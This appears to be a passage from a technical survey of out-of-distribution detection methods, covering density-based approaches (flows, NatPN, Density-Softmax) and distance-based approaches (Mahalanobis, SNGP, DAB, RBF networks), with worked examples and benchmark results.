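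A better density model is not necessarily better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Li and colleagues trained flows of several sizes on faces and found no strong association between a model's quality and how well it detected CIFAR-10 images. They also report severe failures for a diffusion transformer, a more recent type of image generator.

### Corrections, and data without the problem

Several remedies adjust the density for how simple an input is, measured, for example, by the size of the compressed image file. The problem also occurs with data other than images. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a study of recordings of brain activity, reports that artificially smoothed recordings had higher densities than normal ones, and that segments with flat channels also scored high.

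*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) adds noise to each input before computing its density, with more noise for inputs that are less similar to a stored set of training examples. This restores the expected order, in which in-distribution inputs receive higher densities than out-of-distribution ones. The method works even when the flow receives only noise instead of the image, which suggests that detection depends mostly on the comparison with the stored examples.

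Density estimation works much better on tables of measurements than on images. Kim and colleagues compared a simple flow with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets. The flow had the best average rank and the highest mean AUROC, 0.858, against 0.836 for the next best. They attribute this to most of the tables having fewer than 100 columns, far fewer than the pixels in an image, and to the columns being less strongly related than neighbouring pixels.

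Their claim that none of the 47 datasets shows the reversed ordering depends on a relative definition, under which a dataset shows it only if most of the other detectors outperform the flow by a clear margin. On the yeast dataset, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, but yeast did not count because most of the other detectors also scored below 0.5. The comparison still matters for regression, where the inputs are often tables of this kind. Input density is more likely to work for an engineer predicting a delay from eight attributes than for one predicting depth from a photograph.

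### Evidence from the density of the features

*Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) introduces NatPN, a network designed to predict classes, numbers or counts. An encoder maps the input to a short feature vector z. A linear layer predicts the parameters χ of the target's distribution from z, and a normalising flow estimates the density of z instead of the density of the input. Multiplying this density by a constant gives the evidence n, which acts as the number of imaginary observations behind the prediction.

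The network combines its prediction with a prior, a default that the designer chooses:

χ_post = (n_prior χ_prior + n χ) / (n_prior + n).

Suppose the target is a number, the prior mean is 0 with weight 1, and the network predicts a mean of 5. With evidence of 99, the posterior mean is (1 × 0 + 99 × 5)/100 = 4.95. With evidence of 0.01, it is 0.05/1.01, or about 0.05, which is close to the prior mean.

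The variance follows from a second parameter, the mean of y², which the formula averages in the same way. Charpentier and colleagues set its prior value to 100, which, with a prior mean of 0, gives a variance of 100. If the network predicts a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, its predicted mean of y² is 5² + 1 = 26. The combined variance is then 2.2 at evidence 99 and 99.3 at evidence 0.01. For an unfamiliar input, the output is therefore a wide distribution around the default.

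For K classes, the prior gives each class a probability of 1/K and has weight K. With ten classes and a predicted probability of 0.99, evidence of 90 gives a probability of (1 + 89.1)/100 = 0.90, while evidence of 0.1 gives 0.11. Only the form of χ and the loss differ between classification and regression.

The density must integrate to 1 over the feature space, so the total evidence is fixed, and raising the evidence at the training features lowers it elsewhere. Charpentier and colleagues prove that the evidence tends to zero along almost every ray away from the origin, whereas the confidence of an ordinary softmax classifier tends to 1. A ReLU encoder is eventually linear along such a ray, so the features move away in a straight line and leave the area of high density. The proof requires that the density has no abrupt jumps and that no feature is constant or a linear combination of the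 others within a region where the encoder is linear.

### Tests of the Natural Posterior Network

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, with OOD inputs as the positive class. The score is the evidence or, for the other methods, the disagreement between predictions. "Dropout" makes several predictions with one network while switching off random units, and "ensemble" compares the predictions of several trained networks. The area depends on the share of OOD inputs, so the rows are not comparable.

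| Target and training data | OOD inputs | Dropout | Ensemble | NatPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class, motor measurements | two held-out classes | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.795 |
| Class, CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.731 | 0.825 | 0.778 |
| Class, CIFAR-10 | faces | 0.710 | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Number, bicycle rentals | winter | 0.153 | 0.425 | 0.550 |
| Number, bicycle rentals | spring | 0.137 | 0.213 | 0.233 |
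| Number, bicycle rentals | autumn | 0.151 | 0.220 | 0.278 |
| Number, depth of indoor scenes | street scenes (KITTI) | 0.849 | not tested | 0.932 |

NatPN did best in all but one row, using a single pass through one network. Its predictions were slightly less accurate than the ensemble's on CIFAR-10 (87.9% against 90.0%) and on bicycle rentals (a typical error of 49.9 against 48.0). Modelling the rentals as counts instead of continuous numbers raised NatPN's winter score from 0.550 to 0.852, although the encoder's task was nearly the same. The ensemble's score also rose, from 0.425 to 0.839, so the choice of target distribution mattered more here than the choice of detector.

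NatPN was also nearly perfect at detecting inputs with the wrong scale, such as images whose pixel values had not been converted to the range from 0 to 1. This agrees with the theorem, but a simple range check would catch such inputs. In other tests, the training and OOD inputs came from unrelated tables, and both NatPN and the ensemble scored 1.000, so these tests are of little use for comparing the two.

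The evidence was not always NatPN's best score. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as the out-of-distribution inputs, the entropy of NatPN's predicted class probabilities scored 0.823, against 0.778 for the evidence. When the training data were indoor scenes, even dropout's predicted entropy, which mainly reflects noise in the target, detected street scenes better than NatPN's evidence did (0.981 against 0.932). But dropout's predicted entropy is unreliable. In a network that predicted the strength of concrete, it scored only 0.093 on inputs from a table about the energy use of buildings, where NatPN's evidence scored 1.000.

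### Scaling the output by a density

NatPN needs a prior, and an unsuitable one can distort its predictions. Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Regression*, remove it by using the density to scale the predicted variance directly:

σ²(x) = 1 / (2 p(z) exp(a(z))),

where p(z) is the density of the features and a(z) is a linear function of them. In the formula for the mean, the density cancels. If the density falls by a factor of 100 while a(z) stays the same, the standard deviation becomes ten times as large, from 0.5 to 5 for example, and the predicted mean does not change. NatPN would also have moved the mean towards its prior.

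*Density-Softmax* (Bui and Liu, 2023) introduced the classification counterpart, which rescales the density to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies every logit by it. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.936 at a density of 1 and 0.415 at a density of 0.1. The probabilities approach 1/3 as the density approaches zero, but the most likely class stays the same. Both methods train the whole network, fit a normalising flow to the frozen features, and then retrain the output layer with the density in place.

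Density-Softmax also penalizes the encoder when its greatest local stretching factor differs from 1. The penalty applies to training examples, and the network's structure does not enforce a limit, so it provides no certificate. In one test on heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images, limiting sensitivity with this penalty raised accuracy from 78.6% to 91.2%. The test measured the accuracy of predictions, not the detection of OOD inputs.

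Bui and Liu report the area under the precision-recall curve on two OOD sets for a network trained on CIFAR-100. SNGP is the distance-based detector with residual layers.

| Method | OOD: house numbers | OOD: CIFAR-10 | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.882 | 0.745 | 521 ms |
| NatPN | 0.875 | 0.768 | 613 ms |
| Ensemble | 0.888 | 0.780 | 1,569 ms |
| SNGP | 0.923 | 0.801 | 927 ms |
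| Density-Softmax | 0.910 | 0.804 | 523 ms |

Density-Softmax matched SNGP in the near-OOD case and was slightly worse on house numbers, while running almost as fast as an ordinary network. NatPN barely improved on the ordinary network in the near-OOD case and was worse than it on house numbers, so its strong results in the earlier tests do not hold in every set-up.

For regression, Bui and Liu report how wide the predicted intervals are and whether they contain the true values as often as they should, but not AUROC or FPR95. On temperature forecasts for a different weather station, their method's calibration error was 0.23, compared with 0.25 for an ensemble and 0.58 for an ordinary network that predicts a mean and a variance. The interval widths give a rough check of whether the method detected the change. In the next table, "spread" is the typical predicted standard deviation.

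| Training data → OOD data | Error, in-distribution | Error, OOD | Spread, in-distribution | Spread, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weather station → another | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Red wine → white wine | 0.60 | 0.81 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| Indoor scenes → street scenes | 0.036 | 0.360 | 0.038 | 0.136 |

The spread grew only in the third test, on street scenes, where it became 3.6 times as large while the error became ten times as large. NatPN's spread was almost identical there (0.1356 against 0.1359). For the weather station the spread stayed the same although the error rose by three quarters, and for white wine it shrank. A threshold on the predicted variance would probably have detected few of the inputs in those two tests. A threshold on the density itself might have detected more, because a change in a(z) can cancel a change in p(z), but the paper's main results do not include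 that test.

Bui and Liu also state a theorem for each method that the uncertainty grows steadily with the average distance from an input's features to the training features. This cannot be true of every good density. Suppose the training features form three tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. The average distance to the training features is 0.58 from the centre and 0.67 from a corner, so the empty centre counts as closer to the data than the clusters do, although a good density is low there. The limiting case is sounder, because for suitable density models the density tends to zero as the features move infinitely far away.

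### What the features have to keep

Even a perfectly accurate density estimate on the features fails under feature collapse, because inputs with the same features also get the same evidence and the same scaled output. Charpentier and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to classify shapes, which will probably miss a change of colour because its features need not contain any information about colour.

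An invertible flow on the input keeps every detail, but local pixel patterns dominate the density of images. An encoder trained on a task removes many of those patterns, though it may also remove what distinguishes an unfamiliar object. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted flows to the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet. When the flow was trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers were OOD, the AUROC was 0.73, far better than on pixels but not good. When the flow was trained on faces or house numbers, the AUROC was close to 1.

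The features had 1,792 dimensions, not far below the images' 3,072, so the smaller number of dimensions cannot fully explain the gain, and the content of the features matters more. Kim and colleagues similarly found that a flow on features from pre-trained networks was the best of seven detectors on nine of ten image and text datasets, but its AUROC ranged from 0.953 on CIFAR-10 to 0.584 on house numbers and 0.501 on film reviews.

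Joint training can encourage collapse. NatPN computes evidence from the density of z without a determinant term for the encoder, so the encoder can raise the evidence on training examples by squeezing their features together. In the hybrid model, the determinant term cancels this gain. Density-Regression and Density-Softmax avoid the incentive by freezing the encoder before they fit the density, but freezing does not restore information the encoder has already lost. The Lipschitz penalty in Density-Softmax does not prevent collapse either, because it only limits stretching in the direction that the encoder stretches most.

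### The case for modelling inputs and targets together

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, argue that a full account of uncertainty needs the joint distribution of inputs and targets,

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x).

The first factor covers domain uncertainty, or whether the input belongs to the training distribution. The second covers noise in the target and disagreement about the model. Ordinary predictive uncertainty takes the input as given, so it leaves out the first factor. The hybrid model is the main example of a network that includes both.

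One of their arguments is a bound on ensembles. An ensemble of M networks predicts the average of their probabilities. For each class, this average is at most the largest member's probability, and at least that probability divided by M. Taking logarithms and averaging over the classes gives

A ≤ H ≤ A + log M,

where H is the entropy of the ensemble's prediction and A is the average of −log max_m p_m(y|x). The usual measure of disagreement, the mutual information between the target and the choice of network, is also at most log M. For five networks this is 1.61, which they reach when each is certain of a different class. Beyond that point, a stranger input cannot raise the measure. If all five networks give the same class a probability of 0.99, the entropy is only 0.08, even if the input is completely unfamiliar.

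The second case is the more serious problem, and it does not depend on the bound. A score with an upper limit can still separate two groups perfectly, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. With ten classes, the entropy is already limited to 2.30, however many networks there are. The bound is also less relevant to regression, where detectors often measure disagreement by the variance of the predicted means. If two networks predict 0 and 1,000, the variance of their predictions is 250,000, although their mutual information is at most log 2.

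The experiments support the claim that disagreement can be a poor detector. Aldomà and colleagues trained five small networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% images of house numbers. Disagreement among the networks was not systematically higher on the house numbers, and it rose and fell with the measure of noise in the target. The researchers then removed images in order of uncertainty, starting with the most uncertain, and measured accuracy on the rest. Disagreement gave the worst results, the noise measure and the maximum softmax probability did better, and the softmax probability multiplied by the input's true density did best.

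That last result is an upper limit on how much a density estimate could help, because the true density is not available in practice. Glow, for example, would have assigned the same house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. The networks were also only about 68% accurate on CIFAR-10, so stronger ensembles might behave differently.

Aldomà and colleagues discuss the view that p(x) is too hard to estimate for images, text and other complex data, and that distances between features or other scores work without it. They accept the difficulty and say that more computing power would not remove it, but they still recommend approximating the density, for example to filter inputs before they reach the predictor. The results on tables of measurements suggest that this is already practical for some regression tasks.

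The second view is that the product hides the cause of the uncertainty. An input with a density of 0.1 on a relative scale and a class probability of 0.9 has the same product as one with a density of 0.9 and a class probability of 0.1. The first may need a new training example, while the second may need a clearer photograph. Reporting density and class probability separately keeps these cases distinct.

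Another problem with the product is that in high dimensions the density determines almost every comparison. The log densities of two images can differ by thousands, while the logs of their class probabilities usually differ by only a few units. The hybrid model needed a small λ in training for the same reason, and a detector that multiplies the two factors needs a similar weight. The ranking also depends on the coordinates, because the density does. These are problems with using the product as a score, and they don't change the fact that p(y|x) alone contains no information about whether x is familiar.

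## Experiments with networks that measure distance to the training data

A distance score, like a density, can be used for both classification and regression, but it needs only a summary of the training data and a way to measure how far a new input is from it. The methods below mostly measure distance between features, so feature collapse can make all of them fail.

These methods differ in what they add to an ordinary network. The Mahalanobis distance method leaves the network unchanged and stores a few averages of the training features. SNGP limits the weights of the hidden layers and replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. DAB inserts a narrow layer and a learned codebook before the output layer. Radial basis function networks compute their outputs directly from distances.

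### The Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector lies from a class, relative to how much the features of that class usually vary. Let μ_k be the average feature vector of class k in the training data. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies around the class averages and which features vary together. The squared distance to class k is

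d_k² = (h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k),

and the detection score is the smallest of these values over all classes.

Suppose a network has two features, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. One class is centred at (0, 0) and another at (4, 0). For a difference (a, b) from a centre, the formula becomes (a² + b² − 1.6ab)/0.36. The feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both at an ordinary distance of 1.41 from the first centre.

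| Feature vector | d² to the class at (0, 0) | d² to the class at (4, 0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.1 | 41.1 | 1.1 |
| (1, −1) | 10.0 | 14.4 | 10.0 |

If the features of a class follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 95% of its members have a squared distance below 5.99. A detector with that threshold accepts (1, 1), where both features rise, and flags (1, −1), where one rises and the other falls.

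The log density of a Gaussian with covariance Σ is −d²/2 plus a constant, where d is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean. The distance is therefore also a density score, under the strong assumption that the features follow such a distribution. For regression, the same kind of score could be computed from one mean and one covariance matrix over all training features. It would work badly if the features formed a ring, for example, because the empty center would have the highest estimated density.

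How well the score works depends heavily on the features. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) applied the score to a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers, 50 classes from CIFAR-100 and random noise. The average AUROC was only 0.679, while the distance to nearby training features, measured using only their direction, reached 0.897 on the same network.

Ray then built a detector called GOEN. It combines features from an earlier and a later layer, scales them to length 1 and computes their Mahalanobis distance. A small extra network turns that distance, the similarity to the nearest class average and the entropy of the class probabilities into a single score. The average AUROC rose to 0.948, but the comparison favours GOEN. Its extra network learned from noise and house numbers, two of the three kinds of OOD input in the test, though not from the same images. The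 underlying classifier was also more accurate, at 93.1% against 87.1% for the network behind the other two scores.

### Whether tight classes help

Ray trained GOEN with and without CenterLoss, a popular penalty on the squared distance between an example's features and the centre of its class. The penalty encourages each class to form a tight cluster, and a distance score seems likely to work best when classes are clustered this way.

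| OOD images | AUROC with CenterLoss | AUROC without CenterLoss |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.916 | 0.937 |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 0.896 | 0.908 |
| Random noise | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.937 | 0.948 |

Detection was worse with the penalty on all three sets, while accuracy was slightly higher (93.4% against 93.1%). This is weak evidence for Ray's conclusion that CenterLoss significantly degrades detection, because the version without the penalty ran only once. The version with it ran from five random starting points, and its average AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945. The single run without the penalty beat all five, which would happen one time in six even if the penalty made no difference.

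Ray's suggestion that tight clusters compress the space between classes cannot be the whole explanation. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread of the features, so shrinking all features by the same factor leaves every distance unchanged. Ray's other suggestion, that the covariance matrix becomes unreliable, is more plausible. If training features hardly vary in some direction, a small deviation in that direction produces a very large distance, even for a new in-distribution image. Tightening the clusters may also cause ordinary feature collapse, removing information that distinguishes unfamiliar objects.

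### Why SNGP aims at awareness of distance

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) changes the network itself. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced it, and *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory and the tests. (The first author of both papers is not the Liu who proposed the energy score.) Both papers argue that a network can estimate uncertainty well only if it is aware of an input's distance from the training data.

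Training examples contain no information about the labels of inputs from outside the training distribution, so the argument is that the designer should choose the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss for those inputs. Suppose there are ten classes and the network gives one class a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The cross-entropy loss is 0.09 if the favoured class is right and 4.61 if it is wrong. Equal probabilities give a loss of 2.30 whatever the true class is, and every other prediction has a higher worst-case loss. The best overall prediction is then the mixture that ProoD uses, which weights the classifier's probabilities by p(i|x), the probability that the input is in-distribution, and equal probabilities by 1 − p(i|x).

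To use this mixture, a network needs an estimate of p(i|x). Liu, Padhy and colleagues reason that this requires a good measure of how far the input is from the training data. They call a network distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty rises steadily with the input's average distance to the training data, where distance reflects meaning and not just pixel values. An ordinary output layer is not distance-aware, because its confidence depends on the input's distance to the boundary between classes.

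The proof covers the mixture but not the step from p(i|x) to distance, so a detector that estimated p(i|x) well in another way would do just as well. The definition also fits the method poorly. Like the theorems by Bui and Liu, it uses the average distance to the training data, which can make an empty gap between clusters count as familiar. A Gaussian process correctly gives the gap a higher variance.

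The worst-case assumption is also cautious. Liu, Padhy and colleagues note that an unfamiliar class may resemble a known one. For example, a network trained to recognise trucks could sensibly favour "truck" over "cat" when given a pickup truck.

### How SNGP works

The first change limits the weights of the hidden layers. After each training step, SNGP estimates the largest singular value of every weight matrix. If the estimate exceeds a chosen limit c, SNGP multiplies the matrix by c divided by the estimate. In residual layers, a limit below 1 would give the two-sided distance bounds described earlier. Liu, Padhy and colleagues do not require these bounds and choose c on held-out data, so SNGP only encourages the features to preserve distance.

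The other change replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a method that predicts a mean and a variance for each input from its similarity to the training examples. The similarity between two feature vectors is

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2),

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With a single noise-free training example whose target is y, the predicted mean is k·y and the variance is 1 − k². The table shows the result for y = 5.

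| Distance from the training example | Similarity k | Predicted mean | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 3.03 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

Far from the data, the mean returns to zero and the variance reaches its maximum. The variance hardly changes beyond a distance of about 3, so it can be used to separate points near the data from distant ones, but not to rank distant points by how far away they are.

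An exact Gaussian process has to invert a matrix with one row for every training example, and the work grows with the cube of their number. SNGP avoids this with random features. It computes

φ(h) = √(2/D) cos(Wh + b),

where W and b are random numbers that stay fixed and D is 1,024 in the main image tests. The product φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) approximates k(h, h′). Each logit is then a weighted sum φ(h)ᵀβ, and ordinary training can learn the weights β.

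In the last pass through the training data, SNGP also builds a matrix

M = τI + Σ p(1 − p) φφᵀ,

where the sum runs over the training examples, p is the predicted probability in a two-class problem and τ is a small constant. The variance for a new input is φᵀM⁻¹φ. Each training example adds to M in its own direction and so lowers the variance of inputs similar to it. To get class probabilities, the network divides the logits by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, for example, the top probability is 0.936 at v = 0 and 0.70 at v = 10.

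For regression, the same layer is trained with a squared-error loss and outputs φᵀβ as its prediction, and the factor p(1 − p) becomes 1. Once the features are fixed, the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie, not on their targets, so it measures how unfamiliar an input is rather than how noisy its target is.

The regression version is closer to the theory in that every training example counts equally. In classification, a training example with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.25 φφᵀ to M, while one with a probability of 0.99 adds only about 0.01 φφᵀ. Confidently classified examples therefore lower the variance in their region less than the same number of ambiguous examples would.

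### Tests of SNGP

An ensemble of ten ordinary networks, trained on two-dimensional toy data with two classes, was uncertain only near the boundary between the classes and stayed confident about points far from the data. SNGP's uncertainty rose in all directions away from the data, much like that of an exact Gaussian process. The uncertainty of a network with SNGP's output layer but no limits on its hidden layers still depended strongly on the class boundary.

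Liu, Padhy and colleagues tested the two changes separately on images. They trained each version ten times and used the maximum softmax probability as the score. The table gives AUROC.

| Network | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / house numbers | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| Limited hidden layers only | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
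| Gaussian process output only | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| Ensemble of ten SNGP networks | 0.967 | 0.920 | 0.838 | 0.819 |

Almost all of the gain came from the output layer. Limiting the hidden layers made no clear difference on images, since its largest effect, from 0.835 to 0.846, was smaller than the variation between runs (about 0.02). SNGP helped much more with house numbers than with the near-OOD sets, where an ordinary ensemble did better. SNGP's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the ordinary network's.

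Other kinds of data give more support to the theory. In one test, the network had to recognise chatbot requests outside the 150 services it knew. AUROC was 0.897 for the ordinary network, 0.922 with limited hidden layers, 0.941 with the new output layer and 0.969 with both, slightly above an ensemble's 0.964. In a test on DNA sequences from 10 known and 60 unknown classes of bacteria, the two changes together raised AUROC from 0.640 to 0.672, which is still poor.

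The choice of score mattered as much as the choice of network. SNGP's AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.960 to 0.984 with the Dempster-Shafer uncertainty score. This score depends only on the sum of the exponentials of the logits, so it ranks inputs exactly as the energy does. The energy is better justified in SNGP than in an ordinary network, because the cosines keep the logits bounded and the Gaussian process moves them towards zero for inputs far from the training data.

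The regression test covers much less. Liu, Padhy and colleagues fitted the output layer alone, without hidden layers, to a one-dimensional curve with training points in two clumps. Away from these points, the predicted mean returned to zero and the variance grew, as in an exact Gaussian process, apart from small ripples from the cosines. They did not measure detection in this test.

### A learned codebook

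SNGP condenses the training data into the matrix M. *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) introduces DAB (Distance Aware Bottleneck), which summarises the data with a short list of typical feature patterns instead. DAB turns each input into a bell curve over a few features (eight for CIFAR-10) and learns the list, called a codebook, as a set of further bell curves. The codebook entries do not belong to particular classes, so DAB needs no change for regression, whereas DUQ, an earlier detector with one centre per class, is harder to extend to regression.

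DAB measures the distance from an input's bell curve p to an entry q with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a single feature, this is

D(p, q) = log(σ_q/σ_p) + (σ_p² + (μ_p − μ_q)²) / (2σ_q²) − ½.

If the means are 3 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the divergence is 4.5. If the entry's standard deviation is 3 instead, the divergence falls to 1.15, because the means are then only one of the entry's standard deviations apart. When the two standard deviations are equal, the divergence is half the squared Mahalanobis distance.

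The uncertainty is a weighted average of the distances D to all entries. Each entry's weight is proportional to its overall frequency times exp(−αD), so the nearest entry usually dominates. With α = 1 and two equally common entries at distances 1 and 6, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007 and the uncertainty is 1.03. If the distances are 20 and 22 instead, the uncertainty is 20.2. A detector can therefore flag inputs whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

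Training minimises

prediction loss + β (rate + α × average distance).

The rate is how much information the choice of entry carries about the example. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of data compression, studies how low the rate can be for a given average distance. The procedure repeatedly adjusts the network, assigns the training examples to entries, moves the entries towards their examples and updates how common each entry is. The network therefore has to keep its features close to a small codebook while still predicting the target.

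DAB outputs a distance alongside its prediction but does not use it to change the prediction, so the surrounding system has to act when the distance is large. By contrast, on an unfamiliar input the Natural Posterior Network's prediction returns to its prior, and SNGP's prediction moves towards equal probabilities.

### Tests of DAB

Apostolopoulou and colleagues trained DAB on CIFAR-10 with ten codebook entries. DAB added about 22,000 weights to a network of 36.5 million. The AUROC figures are averages over ten runs.

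| Method | OOD: house numbers | OOD: CIFAR-100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.956 | 0.892 | 96.2% |
| DUQ | 0.940 | 0.817 | 94.9% |
| SNGP | 0.971 | 0.908 | 95.9% |
| Ensemble of five | 0.970 | 0.916 | 96.6% |
| DAB | 0.986 | 0.922 | 95.9% |

DAB did best on both sets with one pass through one network. The gain comes from using distance as the score, since the maximum softmax probability of the same DAB network reached only 0.959 and 0.889. The lead over SNGP on house numbers is less certain, because SNGP reached 0.984 with its better score in the tests by Liu, Padhy and colleagues.

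The codebook needs enough entries and enough features. AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.746 with one entry and 0.912 with five. With two features instead of eight, AUROC was 0.678.

The weight β controls how strongly training pulls the features towards the codebook, and therefore how compact they become. Raising β from 0.0001 to 0.001 increased the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.70 to 0.922, and raising it to 0.01 lowered the AUROC only to 0.914. Compact features helped detection considerably here, which does not fit a general rule that compactness is harmful. The difference may arise because DAB learns the spread of each codebook entry during training, whereas GOEN measures the spread afterwards.

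On ImageNet, DAB used 1,000 entries and a pretrained network. The OOD set was ImageNet-O, which contains 2,000 images chosen because a standard network had classified them confidently. DAB's AUROC was 0.743 when training also updated the pretrained network and 0.732 when it did not, compared with 0.642 for an ensemble of five networks. The ensemble's score was based on class probabilities, and the way ImageNet-O was collected puts such scores at a disadvantage. DAB was less accurate than the ensemble (76.1% against 78.4%).

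For regression, Apostolopoulou and colleagues first fitted one-dimensional curves. In the harder case, the training points lay in two clusters, one between −5 and −2 and the other between 2 and 5. Many methods are overconfident in the gap between such clusters, but DAB's uncertainty rose there. DAB had two codebook entries, as many as there were clusters, which made the task easier.

They then trained a small network to predict the energy efficiency of buildings from a tabular dataset in the public UCI repository. The OOD inputs came from four other tabular datasets. DAB had four features and two codebook entries. The table gives AUROC with the standard deviation over ten runs.

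| OOD table | Ensemble of two | Ensemble of four | DAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | 0.916 ± 0.025 | 0.977 ± 0.008 | 0.982 ± 0.008 |
| Concrete strength | 0.898 ± 0.043 | 0.967 ± 0.020 | 0.978 ± 0.011 |
| Protein structure | 0.875 ± 0.059 | 0.971 ± 0.018 | 0.989 ± 0.017 |
| Boston house prices | 0.888 ± 0.043 | 0.969 ± 0.028 | 0.988 ± 0.008 |

DAB clearly beat the ensembles of two. Its lead over the ensembles of four is between 0.005 and 0.019, about as large as the variation between runs. DAB leads in all four rows, but the rows share their training data, so they are not independent confirmations. It is safer to conclude that DAB matched the ensembles of four with roughly the resources of one network.

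The task is also easy, because the OOD inputs come from unrelated tables, as in some tests of the Natural Posterior Network. A harder test would use buildings of an unfamiliar type described by the same columns.

### Radial basis function networks

Radial basis function networks become uncertain far from their training data. Each unit outputs exp(−β‖x − c‖²), where c is the unit's centre and β here sets how narrow the unit is. At β = 1, the output is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.0001 at a distance of 3. These networks were popular in the 1990s. The output layer of LeNet-5, an early network for reading digits, compared the network's features with a stored vector for each class. Softmax later replaced such output layers because it was easier to train.

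Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, brought the idea back for modern networks. Their network computes a distance d_k from the features to each class, chooses the class with the smallest distance and rejects the input if even that distance exceeds a threshold. The training loss for an example of class y is

d_y + Σ_{j≠y} max(0, λ − d_j),

which pulls the features towards the right class and pushes them at least λ away from the others. With λ = 10 and distances of 1, 4 and 12, where the first class is correct, the loss is 1 + 6 + 0 = 7. If examples of unfamiliar inputs are available, the second term applied to all classes pushes those away too.

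Habib Zadeh and colleagues argued that adversarial perturbations exploit regions where an ordinary classifier is confident despite having no data, and that rejecting inputs in those regions would stop the attacks. They reported that the network was very resistant to several attacks on MNIST. This argument is incomplete because the rejection rule limits where the features of an accepted input may lie but not how far a small perturbation can move them. An attacker who knows the rule can aim for the centre of a wrong class instead of an empty region.

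### Stacking the units

The older networks had only one layer of these units, which restricted what they could learn. Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, explain why stacking several layers had failed. Training tends to place centres near all classes but one. Examples of the remaining class are far from every centre, so their output is the zero vector, and the last layer learns to map zero to that class. Unfamiliar inputs are also far from every centre, so their output is zero too, and the network confidently assigns them to the same class.

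The remedy passes a running number from layer to layer. Each layer multiplies the number it receives by a correction factor of 1.05, caps the result at 1, and multiplies all its unit responses by it. The largest response after this scaling is the number passed to the next layer. If the largest responses in three layers are 0.9, 0.01 and 0.8 before scaling, the running number is 0.9, 0.0095 and then 0.0079, and no class can have a confidence above 0.0083, however well the final features match it. A single layer in which the input is far from every centre therefore keeps the confidence low.

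In early trials, the network bypassed this by learning some extremely wide units that responded to every input. Khanna and colleagues therefore made wide units respond more weakly. They also replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. These outputs need not sum to one, so the network can reject every class.

On MNIST, a four-layer network classified more than 97.5% of test digits correctly and reached an AUROC of 0.95 for detecting both images of clothing and Japanese characters. The FPR95 was 32% for clothing and 35% for the characters. Repeated multiplication by numbers below 1 weakens the training signal in deeper networks, so for harder images Khanna and colleagues put four or five layers on top of fixed features from large pre-trained models. The table gives near-OOD AUROC with features from DINOv2, an image model from Meta. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of the ImageNet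 classes.

| Training data | Maximum softmax probability | Multi-layer radial basis network | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.839 | 0.892 | 0.952 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.791 | 0.902 | 0.948 |
| ImageNet | 0.678 | 0.788 | 0.838 |

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to one bell curve fitted to all training features, regardless of class. This cancels variation the classes share. The multi-layer network beat the maximum softmax probability in all 16 comparisons, which covered near-OOD and far-OOD sets and two pre-trained models. The relative Mahalanobis distance on the same features beat the multi-layer network in 14 of the 16, and it requires no new layers to be trained for detection.

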